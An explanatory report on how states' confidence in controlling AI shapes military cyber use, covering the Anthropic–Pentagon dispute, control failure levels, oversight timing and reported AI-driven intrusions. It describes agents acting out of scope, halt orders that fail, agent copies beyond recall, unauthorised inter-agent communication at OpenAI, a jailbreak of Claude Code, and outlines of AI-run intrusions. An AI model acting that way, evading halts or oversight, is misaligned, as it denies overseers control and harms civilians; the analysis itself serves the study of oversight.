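# How States' Confidence in Controlling AI Leads to Its Military Use, Especially in Cyberwarfare

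## What does it mean for a state to control an AI system?

A state controls an AI system when its officials have both the right to decide what the system is for and the practical means to make it do that and nothing else. A government can have the right without the means. This gap matters in military affairs because a state's belief that it controls a system leads it to deploy the system where the stakes are high, so any error in that belief can do serious harm. The same error about a program that sorts office mail would do almost no harm.

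Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that developers train on very large datasets to produce answers and take actions that resemble a person's. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, can work as an AI agent, pursuing a task over many steps without its user directing each one. Militaries have begun to use agents in offensive cyber operations, which enter, disrupt or damage another party's computer systems without permission.

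Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, so the model can behave in ways they did not intend. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists this among the undisputed facts in a lawsuit between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US government. According to the order, the risk grows when a model acts in the world with little or no human supervision.

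### Authority, technical control and containment

Authority over an AI system is the recognised right to decide what it is used for and to give it orders. Laws, contracts and chains of command confer this right. Technical control is the ability to make the system do only what its operators order, and to stop it in time. Someone can have one without the other, as when a general retains authority over a battalion that has stopped answering the radio, or a thief with a stolen password has considerable technical control over a server but no authority over it.

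Much writing on "loss of control" never says what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make this complaint and offer a definition: control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give four requirements:

- Whoever is in charge must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- A control loop must work, which means that it senses what is happening, decides what to do next and intervenes, again and again until it reaches the goal.
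- The arrangement needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way ("requisite variety", in the language of cybernetics).
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

A state's authority only lets it set an AI agent's goals, as a minister does by signing an order. The state's ability to see what the agent is doing and interrupt it depends on machines, staff and networks, which the order doesn't change.

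This definition is broader than a commander needs, since it covers whether people get what they want from the world as well as whether a machine follows instructions. But it shows that whether a system is under control depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A cyber unit may lose control of one agent while the state keeps control of the campaign, because someone can still disconnect the network the agent runs on.

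Containment, a narrower concept, consists of the technical barriers that keep an agent inside a permitted environment, such as a sealed test network or a firewall that blocks all but a few addresses. These barriers limit where an agent can act but do not make it follow orders. An agent in a perfectly sealed network can still delete the wrong files there. Nor is containment necessary for obedience, since an agent with open internet access may follow its instructions exactly. A state that has tested its barriers knows roughly how far damage could spread, but it has learned little about how the agent will behave inside them.

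### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute over who decides how the military uses a model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a dedicated version, Claude Gov. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

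In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the service without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of a risk of sabotage or subversion.

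Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reasons that concerned technical control, while Hegseth's reply concerned authority. In Anthropic's view, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon also denied wanting the prohibited uses, with its spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Both sides could therefore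 describe the dispute as one over who sets the limits on Claude's use.

Hegseth made the formal designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On August 27, the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 was unlawful. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation, made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). It upheld that designation on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

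The two-to-one ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but not bar it from the whole federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

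If the department wins the litigation outright, it will have the undisputed right to use any model it buys for any lawful purpose. Some evidence from the case suggests that winning would not affect whether the model does what it is told. The restrictions that the department fought were purely contractual. Anthropic claimed a say over two uses of its model, but it could not enforce the restrictions technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Removing the restrictions would therefore not change the system itself. The government also conceded, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded, that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings its users cannot read. If that is right, switching to a more compliant vendor would settle the dispute over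 authority but leave the department with the same problem of technical control.

The opposing argument is serious, because a vendor's values do enter the model during training. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, pointed out that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and he thought the department could reasonably fear that it would build in more. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected to the California decision on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. From the state's point of view, a model that refuses a lawful order is a failure of technical control. The case for this fear is weaker after delivery. The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once deployed,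 according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the appeals court relied on the company's role in training and on updates it could in theory supply. In the California record, an update means a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

Officials have nonetheless tended to speak of authority and control as if they were the same thing. After the D.C. Circuit sided with the department, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "military authority and operational control" belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. A court can grant authority, but neither a court nor the president can grant operational control. The president can restrict what vendors do, however, and The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt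 AI faster, protect models from China* describes a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, that forbids them to disable, degrade or modify, without government approval, a system that US forces depend on. Winning on authority might even weaken technical control. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They made that prediction in a brief for one side, and nobody has yet shown that it is happening.

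### Levels of control failure

People use "loss of control" to describe very different events. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* distinguishes four: an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention, and a system that no one can bring back under control. To illustrate the differences, suppose a military unit orders an agent to disable one server in an enemy's air-defence network.

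- **Wrong recommendation.** The agent proposes the wrong server. An analyst notices and rejects the proposal, and nothing has happened outside the unit's own office.
- **Out-of-scope action.** The agent finds its route blocked and goes through a hospital's network, which was not on the list of permitted targets. The unit sees this and stops it.
- **Failed intervention.** The unit orders a halt and the screen confirms it, but a second process that the agent started elsewhere goes on working and shuts down the hospital's systems before anyone can reach it.
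- **No recall.** Copies of the agent run on machines that the unit cannot find or cannot enter. Nobody has a command that would end the operation.

For a state, losing control of an AI system means no longer being able to prevent, interrupt or contain its consequential out-of-scope actions in the time available. This can happen without the system rebelling or gaining power. The agent in the example may only be trying very hard to finish its task, but that does not reduce the harm to the hospital. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone can be enough, and systems far short of superintelligence can cause it.

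Out-of-scope actions deserve attention even when operators catch them in time, because they show that the agent did not stay within its limits and that something else had to enforce them. If that safeguard was an alert analyst, keeping the next operation within scope depends on her being alert again.

### People in the loop and on the loop

Governments usually answer worries about control by promising that a human will be involved. This can mean either that a person must approve each consequential action before the system takes it (a human "in the loop") or that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene (a human "on the loop"). Ruling out weapons that operate "without human involvement," in Parnell's phrase, would allow both arrangements and would not specify how much the person involved could do.

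For the person on the loop the difficulty is time. Eurasia Review breaks a response into steps: someone must detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the intervention and confirm that it worked. The person protects the operation only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(deliver) + *t*(confirm) < *T*,

where *T* is the time left before unacceptable harm. Suppose that an agent can log in to a forbidden network and wipe a disk within ten seconds, and that its supervisor needs twenty seconds to notice the alert. She is then reading a history of the event. Training her to decide faster will not help, since detection alone has used up the time. In such cases people have to set the limits beforehand, and mechanisms that the agent cannot rewrite have to enforce them.

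A person in the loop avoids this race because the agent waits for her, but she may struggle to know what she is approving. Someone or something has to decide which actions are consequential enough to need her approval, and if the agent decides, she reviews only the actions it selects. If she relies on the agent's own summary of the target network, she will not catch mistakes in that summary. In the terms used by Chin and colleagues, she is the deciding part of a control loop whose sensing part is broken. She also needs enough time and authority to refuse.

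An officer may be responsible for an AI system because her name is on a form, even if she has little practical control over it. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) describes how responsibility can stay formally with humans while the practical capacity to understand and intervene is scattered among models, operators, private companies, cloud infrastructure and public authorities. People can also monitor a system without understanding what they see. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Unauthorised communication among agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but the people who could see it had not recognised its significance.

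### Confidence and the evidence for it

Confidence in control is the probability that decision-makers assign to keeping technical control in a given use. They are overconfident when this probability is higher than the evidence supports, so a state that avoids failures by luck can be overconfident and never find out. Small differences between confidence and evidence add up with repeated use. A ministry that puts its chance of keeping control at 99 percent per operation will expect one failure in a hundred operations, but if its test record supports only 90 percent, it should expect ten.

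Assurance is the testing, review and monitoring meant to justify confidence in that control. The department and its cloud providers tested Claude by giving each new model prompts that mimic real applications and comparing its responses with those of earlier models and of people. Such a test is good evidence about wrong recommendations, but weaker evidence about whether a halt order reaches every process that an agent has started on other machines. An evaluator can check this by giving the order in the middle of a task and inspecting those machines. Neither the agent's own report that it has stopped nor a confirmation on the main screen is sufficient. Eurasia Review recommends keeping records from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions, stored where the AI cannot change them.

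When those records are missing or unreliable, the article treats control as unverified. The organisation must then show that its control still holds, with a "proportionate reduction in permissions" until it can. Usually the opposite happens, and operations continue because nobody can prove that anything dangerous is going on. The proposed rule seems right for consequential missions, but much depends on how "proportionate" is interpreted. A wartime commander with a gap in the logs and an agent that appears to be working will have reasons to consider a very small reduction proportionate.

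## Where are states already using advanced AI in cyber operations?

Most of the public evidence that states use advanced AI in cyber operations concerns the United States and China. American officials have published strategies, budgets and testimony about how they plan to use AI, but none of these documents describes an attack carried out by an AI agent. The evidence about China consists of detailed accounts of intrusions, mostly from victims and security companies. The Chinese government denies such accusations.

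An official statement is good evidence of what a government intends, but weaker evidence of what its operators do. Unnamed officials who talk to a newspaper may well be right, but readers cannot tell how much they know or why they are talking. A security company that investigates a break-in can often reconstruct what the attacker's software did, command by command, but it usually has to infer who ran the software from clues such as language, working hours and choice of targets. Its account may therefore be reliable about how the AI worked but unreliable about which government, if any, gave the orders.

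### What the US government says it is doing

The White House officially committed to using AI agents in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released on March 6, 2026. The strategy says the government will rapidly adopt "agentic AI" in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Disruption probably includes attacks, because the strategy also says the government will use its full range of offensive cyber operations. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets the sentence about agentic AI as a sign that Washington now sees autonomous agents as instruments of attack as well as defence. But the strategy does not assign the agents a particular task or say which decisions people will keep. It also says US cyber operations supported the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but does not say AI played any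 part in them.

Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, testified to a House committee in April that the department must adopt AI "across the range of cyber operations" (Sutton, 2026, *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*). She said AI would automate work in "lower risk areas", freeing people for tasks that need specialised skill. She did not say which areas count as lower risk. A country that detects a scan of its network might see it as hostile even if the officer who ordered it considered it routine.

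US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, requested $138 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal year 2027, up from $5 million in 2026, according to budget documents quoted in Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The percentage is correct but overstates the change because the starting figure was so small. MeriTalk reported that the command moved the $5 million out of its operations budget to start the programme. Cyber Command was already working on AI before it had a budget line for it, and had set up an AI task force in 2024. The $138 million is less than one percent of the nearly $20.5 billion that the Pentagon plans to spend on all cyber activities in 2027, also according to MeriTalk. The command expects its AI request to fall to $124 million in 2028 and to about $50 million in each of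 the following two years.

The budget documents also say that AI would help develop targets and automate planning in offensive work, giving operators more options sooner. In defensive work, it would speed up the analysis of malicious software. Some of the money would pay for frameworks for AI agents. The budget groups AI assurance with model training, command and control, and staff development, and Breaking Defense gives no separate sum for it.

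Cyber Command is testing different levels of human oversight of AI but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", its first chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). That promise still allows tools that a human supervises without approving each action. Asked about the danger to civilian infrastructure, Novotny said that existing military rules cover it and that the command checks that "the model is doing what we say". He is also building systems that let operators switch freely between models, including Chinese ones. This protects the command in a dispute with any one vendor, but it makes the checking harder, because testing one model reveals little about how its replacement will behave.

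Officials describe defensive uses in the most detail. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an official Army account, describes two tools that run on the platform the Army uses to monitor its own networks. NimbusAI searches the data and flags threats, GuardianGPT lets soldiers ask questions about the data in ordinary language, and a soldier decides how to intercept the intruder. Lt. Gen. William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting head, similarly told senators that AI would pick out the data analysts most need to see, without entirely removing the human from the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Officials Detail Cyber Plan to Counter China*.

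The US Army's Task Force Lexington is building AI agents to defend and attack networks, and for now a human is in the loop for all their work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The Army has also asked contractors for an attack agent, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, that copies itself across enemy devices, though Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) notes that it isn't publicly known whether a working version exists.

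### Frontier models on classified networks

Military hackers do much of their work on classified networks, so a commercial model is of limited use to them until it runs there. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, that would allow their models to run on these networks. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* says the agreements cover systems that hold top-secret information. The announcement is official, but it does not establish that any of the companies' models has been used in an attack, or what an operator would have to approve if one were.

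A task force at Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is working on the same problem. The evidence for it is weaker because it comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Politico. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that General Joshua Rudd announced the task force in an internal email. Rudd leads both organisations, which U.S. Cyber Command says lets its commander act "at the speed of war". A Cyber Command officer runs the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise.

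The task force is supposed to get powerful models onto the most secret networks faster and work out how to do so safely. Those aims are compatible, but a team responsible for deploying models quickly has a reason to accept weak test evidence, and no public document explains who could overrule it.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The most specific report of American offensive use concerns the NSA and Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The British government's AI Security Institute tested it independently and found that it solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks that no earlier model could complete.

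In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. According to Paganini's (2026) summary of the report, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this. The arrangement was possible despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, because the ban on the company's products contained an exception for it.

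News outlets have reported the NSA's offensive use of Mythos more firmly than the evidence allows. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says that the agency "is using" Mythos for such operations, but then says only that the model "could be used" to break into Chinese or Iranian networks. The Financial Times could not establish whether the engineers take part in live operations or only adapt and set up the model. These accounts don't identify any network that Mythos has entered. They also don't say whether the model picks its own route through a target or gives a human hacker a list of flaws, and human control would work very differently in the two cases.

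Axios had also reported that the NSA has the model, so that claim is better supported. A reasonable reading is that the NSA has Mythos, is preparing it for attacks, and may have begun using it in them. Paganini adds that nobody has confirmed any legal framework or congressional oversight for the arrangement. Either may still exist, because intelligence agencies rarely publish such things.

### Private firms and the August memorandum

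In August 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that lets authorised private firms conduct cyber operations under federal control. The firms may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems, but may not carry out operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force under international law.

The programme permits operations against foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or American interests, unless a group is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. If intelligence agencies cannot show that connection, the group is treated as criminal and can be targeted. Just Security calls the resulting field of operations more opaque and potentially riskier. A firm could follow the rule and still hit hackers whom a foreign government protects or sometimes employs.

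The memorandum does not mention AI. Just Security infers that the administration would probably allow AI agents, because the text does not exclude them and the Pentagon is already moving closer to AI companies. The inference is plausible, but it is a prediction about how officials will apply the memorandum. If they do allow agents, a contractor's employee may supervise an attack. The article therefore recommends that senior officials certify each system beforehand and that contractors have a working way to shut it down.

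### Operations linked to China

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack roughly thirty targets around the world. The group had "jailbroken" the model, getting around the safety training that should have made it refuse. According to Just Security, the attackers then built their own software around Claude and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation, with people doing the rest.

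This is an allegation by one company. Anthropic was well placed to describe Claude's share of the work, since a company that runs a model can usually see what users ask it to do. Its claim that a state was behind the group is harder for anyone else to check. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because publishing the report promoted its model's capabilities but revealed that its safeguards had failed.

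The evidence about who was responsible is weaker for a campaign that the security firm Hunt.io found in June 2026. Its researchers found the attackers' logs and victims' stolen source code on 13 servers in Hong Kong. The attackers had used Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek to rework exploits, look for ways past defences and write phishing pages. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) lists government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan among the targets. It attributes the campaign to "Chinese actors", which could mean a ministry, a contractor or a gang.

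In August, Taiwan's government announced an AI-assisted attack that it called the first of its kind. Officials suspected entities linked to China, but this is the suspicion of a victim that has a long-standing conflict with the accused. Dream, an Israeli AI company, published an analysis claiming that AI agents scouted government systems and stole data before the attack moved to the government's IT suppliers. According to Just Security's account, Dream's analysis supports the claim that agents did the work but adds little about who sent them. It is unclear how much the human operators decided.

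The security company CrowdStrike gives the fullest account of how people and AI agents divide the work. It reports that a China-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, began using Artex on October 17. Artex is a framework that lets language models plan an intrusion and issue the commands. Over the next 11 days the group tried to break into more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and US defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of only nine.

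Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes attacks in which a person chose the targets and set the goals, and a main AI agent passed the work to planning and worker agents. These agents recorded what they learned in a shared store and tried another route when one failed. Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered show the operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent an old mail server export containing authentication keys. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mail. It then combined connection settings from one user's sent messages with a leaked key to reach the internal network.

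In this case the operator chose the targets and let the agent make most of the decisions about how to attack them. A government could truthfully say that a human had directed such an operation, even though no human had chosen most of the steps. Kaspersky, another security company, studied a separate campaign by Chinese-speaking operators against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which it did not link to any known group. It expects the operator's job to change "from setting tasks to monitoring the model's actions".

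In the most serious recent accusation, American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using the AI tool Artex to break into several US agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, the New York Times reported on December 4, 2026. Officials were "quite confident" that the hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They said the hackers had probably used Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center.

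Secondhand reports tend to merge these claims. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) presents Artex as part of the attacks in general. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* links the evidence of AI use to the intrusions at the FBI and the Agriculture Department, and treats the CIA breach separately. If that is right, officials are most confident of China's role in the CIA breach, where the use of AI is least clear.

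Anyone can now run Artex, so finding it on a victim's network would not identify the attacker. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer as a tool for defenders, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI warned about the tool on November 13 but did not connect it to the breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft has reported that a different China-aligned group uses Artex, which makes the suspicion of Chinese involvement more plausible but does not prove it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations "politically motivated disinformation".

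### Russia and other states

In November, Google reported the first attack that AI had run from beginning to end, and said the hackers spoke Russian. Their system compared the code of popular programs before and after each security update to find the flaw that the update had fixed. It then wrote an exploit and used it on victims who had not yet installed the update. People had built the system and supplied access to AI models, but nobody approved the individual attacks. The stolen data came mainly from French media, entertainment and education websites.

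This attack is weak evidence about the Russian state. Google named no group or government, and *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google based the attribution on Russian comments in the code, which criminals could also have written. The case shows that attackers can already run this kind of operation without a human in the loop, so a state that keeps one does so by choice.

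Sutton told Congress that hackers in Russia, Iran and North Korea had used AI in cyber operations. She cited private industry analysis, so her testimony is a US official's endorsement of companies' findings and should not count as a second, independent source. Her most specific example was North Korea, which has used AI to create fake identities that help its human agents get jobs at Western firms.

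Britain's known role is in testing. Its AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos, and the British government was among the first to have access to the model, according to Paganini. That access makes British offensive use possible but is not evidence of it. Israel appears in these cases only through Dream, a private company that analysed an attack on someone else. Dream's work does not show how Israel's own intelligence services use AI.

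### What the public record cannot show

Since most state hacking is secret, the public record cannot show which government uses AI the most. The US government publishes budgets and holds hearings, which reveal its plans but not its operations. Chinese operations become public when a victim or a security company detects them, and American companies publish most of these findings. A Chinese researcher with access to compromised networks in Beijing might write a different account. When asked about the December breaches, President Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us," but he did not describe the methods either country uses.

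The known cases also probably over-represent fast, careless attacks with many targets. Google found that the automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that are easy to detect, as Otto notes. An intelligence service that uses AI slowly and carefully would leave fewer traces. CrowdStrike warned that detection tools work only where they are installed, and that Vapor Panda's operators looked for systems without them.

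The most important missing evidence about control is the failure rate. None of these accounts gives the number of operations in which an agent stayed within its orders or the number in which it did not. CrowdStrike's transcripts show an operator stepping in, but not how often he did so because the agent had gone somewhere it shouldn't have. Novotny's assurance that his command proves its models do what it says may be accurate, but the supporting test results are not public. If an agency's agent entered a hospital's network and a supervisor stopped it before it did any harm, the agency would have good reasons to keep the log secret.

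## How does confidence in control become a decision to deploy?

Confidence in control usually leads to deployment through a series of small decisions. A military finds that an AI agent can do something useful and tries it under close supervision. The agent behaves well, so its supervisors let it do more with less checking. Other people start to plan around its work, and eventually removing it would be so disruptive that nobody proposes it. Each decision may be reasonable given the one before, yet the military can end up using the agent in a way that no official would have approved at the start.

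The clearest public example is Task Force Lexington, a small unit in US Army Cyber Command. The command runs and defends the Army's part of the Pentagon's network and attacks other networks. Its leader, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described the unit's work in August and October 2026. He has reasons to present it favourably, but his account is unusually specific about what an agent must do to be given more freedom.

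### Training agents like soldiers

The Army's interest in agents reflects a fear that an enemy's AI could attack its networks faster than people could respond. On April 27, 2026, 14 executives from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft worked through a simulated attack of this kind at the Pentagon. The Army wanted existing tools and planned to pilot promising ones within 30 to 90 days, according to its own account in EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

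Eubank's command set up Task Force Lexington the same month. Its eight to ten members build agents for particular jobs in the cyber force, including those of host analysts, who look for signs of intrusion on individual computers, and exploitation analysts, who look for ways into a target. The task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that imitated human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Eubank said it had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. Test results for the best-known models may therefore be a poor guide to how these agents behave.

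Eubank said in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) that each agent gets a job qualification record, as a soldier would, and then goes on a mission "with a human watching". If it makes a mistake, it goes back for retraining. In August, he said that humans were "all responsible for risk" and that the command had not "turned any agents loose". By then, some agents were already serving in a red team, which attacks the Army's own networks to find weaknesses, and 17 "agentic mission elements" were helping to search the Pentagon's network for intruders every day. A year earlier, FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reported that the red team's new AI tool only predicted routes of attack and recommended responses, while soldiers made the final decisions.

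By October 12 the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents. It ran them first in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and then on the Army's part of the network, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Eubank said none of them "have strayed to this point" and credited the command's "tight framework". He said the command loosens this framework as the agents learn and was working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

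Those statements are in some tension, because if the agents stayed within bounds only because the limits were tight, their clean record is a better reason to keep the limits than to relax them. A careful organisation can relax one limit at a time, watch what happens and keep the power to restore it. Eubank describes something close to that. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. Neither Ceder nor DefenseScoop reports how long an agent must behave well first, or who could overrule the board.

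Officially, the agents still work with a human in the loop, but the routine Eubank described in October sounds looser than approval of each action. Each team of agents checks in daily with its human team, which checks its work, according to MeriTalk. He also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If that rate held, a person reviewing one day's output would have to sample about three months of an officer's work or rely on a summary. In August he had said that humans were "in and on the loop", which is probably more accurate than "in the loop" alone.

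### From watching to acting

An error usually matters more once an agent can act on it. Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI system for monitoring its networks, had an 87 percent success rate at detecting malicious activity as a prototype in 2025, according to FedTech. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* puts the rate at roughly 90 percent by October 2026. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, now wants to let the system "take action" on the threats it finds, he says in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

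Neither percentage shows how often the system raises a false alarm. While the system only alerts people, a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but once it can disconnect computers, the same mistake might cut off a headquarters in the middle of an operation. The Army would therefore need much better evidence to justify giving it that power, even though the software would be just as accurate as before.

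Pugh's Project Griffin is meant to supply agents that respond to attacks. In August he said they would do so together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and he acknowledged that this raised legal and policy questions. By October he described the first contracts as a way to get either an autonomous response within limits an operator sets or a response the agent and operator carry out together. The Army received 108 proposals in the single week it accepted them. Eubank said the open question was "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" People could become readier just by getting used to the agents, even if the agents become no more reliable.

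ECHOTRIBBLE, the attack agent that the same command wants from contractors, would have wide freedom from the start. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", report back as little as possible and erase itself when it has finished, according to Help Net Security's summary. This has military advantages, since an agent that keeps sending messages home from an enemy network is easier to catch. But the agent couldn't check in with a human team every day, and erasing itself might destroy the evidence of whether it had obeyed its orders.

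Lexington's agents are supposed to get more freedom by behaving well, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would need that freedom to do their job at all. The Army may still intend to test ECHOTRIBBLE's agents in stages. It did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

### Reliance and the cost of withdrawal

Officers report that AI saves them a lot of time in cyber work. An Army captain told Garrett that the network-monitoring tool NimbusAI allows "one analyst to act as many". Another captain said that an agent his team built with soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Both captains were describing tools their own teams had developed or introduced, and neither account includes an error rate.

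A commander who saves 85 hours will use them for other work. If the agent later misbehaves, she can withdraw it only by taking people off that work, and the longer the agent has done the job, the fewer of her staff may remember how to do it. Eubank says agents will not replace people, which would help if the command keeps enough staff who can do the work by hand. But he has also said that the command must now augment its workforce and that agents are the fastest way to do it. The task force is already sharing its tools with other military cyber organisations, so withdrawing them might eventually require several agencies to agree.

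Task Force Lexington is too new to show what would be lost by withdrawal. One hint is that officials let the NSA keep using Mythos as an exception to the ban on Anthropic's products. They may simply have judged this use acceptable, but they may also have thought the model too valuable to give up.

### A rule for deciding

The decision to deploy can be put as a simple calculation. Let *p* be the state's confidence in control, *G* the gain from deployment if control holds, and *L* the loss if it fails. Suppose also that the state gains and loses nothing by waiting. Deployment is then worthwhile on average if

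*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the deployment threshold, the lowest confidence at which the state judges deployment worth the risk. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 90, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.90. A state that puts its chance of keeping control at 0.95 expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5, so it deploys. If the true chance is 0.85, the actual expected value is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5. Overestimating its chance of control by ten percentage points therefore leads the state to a bad decision, even though it follows the rule correctly.

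The rule also gives a reason to start small. Suppose an agent can only read network logs, and the gain is 4 and the loss is 6. The threshold is then 0.60, and a modest test record may be enough to justify using the agent. But a record that justifies confidence of 0.70 in this role would not justify letting the agent disconnect computers if the threshold for that were 0.90. Each new permission needs its own evidence, so the stepwise process goes wrong when an organisation treats success at one level as clearing the threshold for the next.

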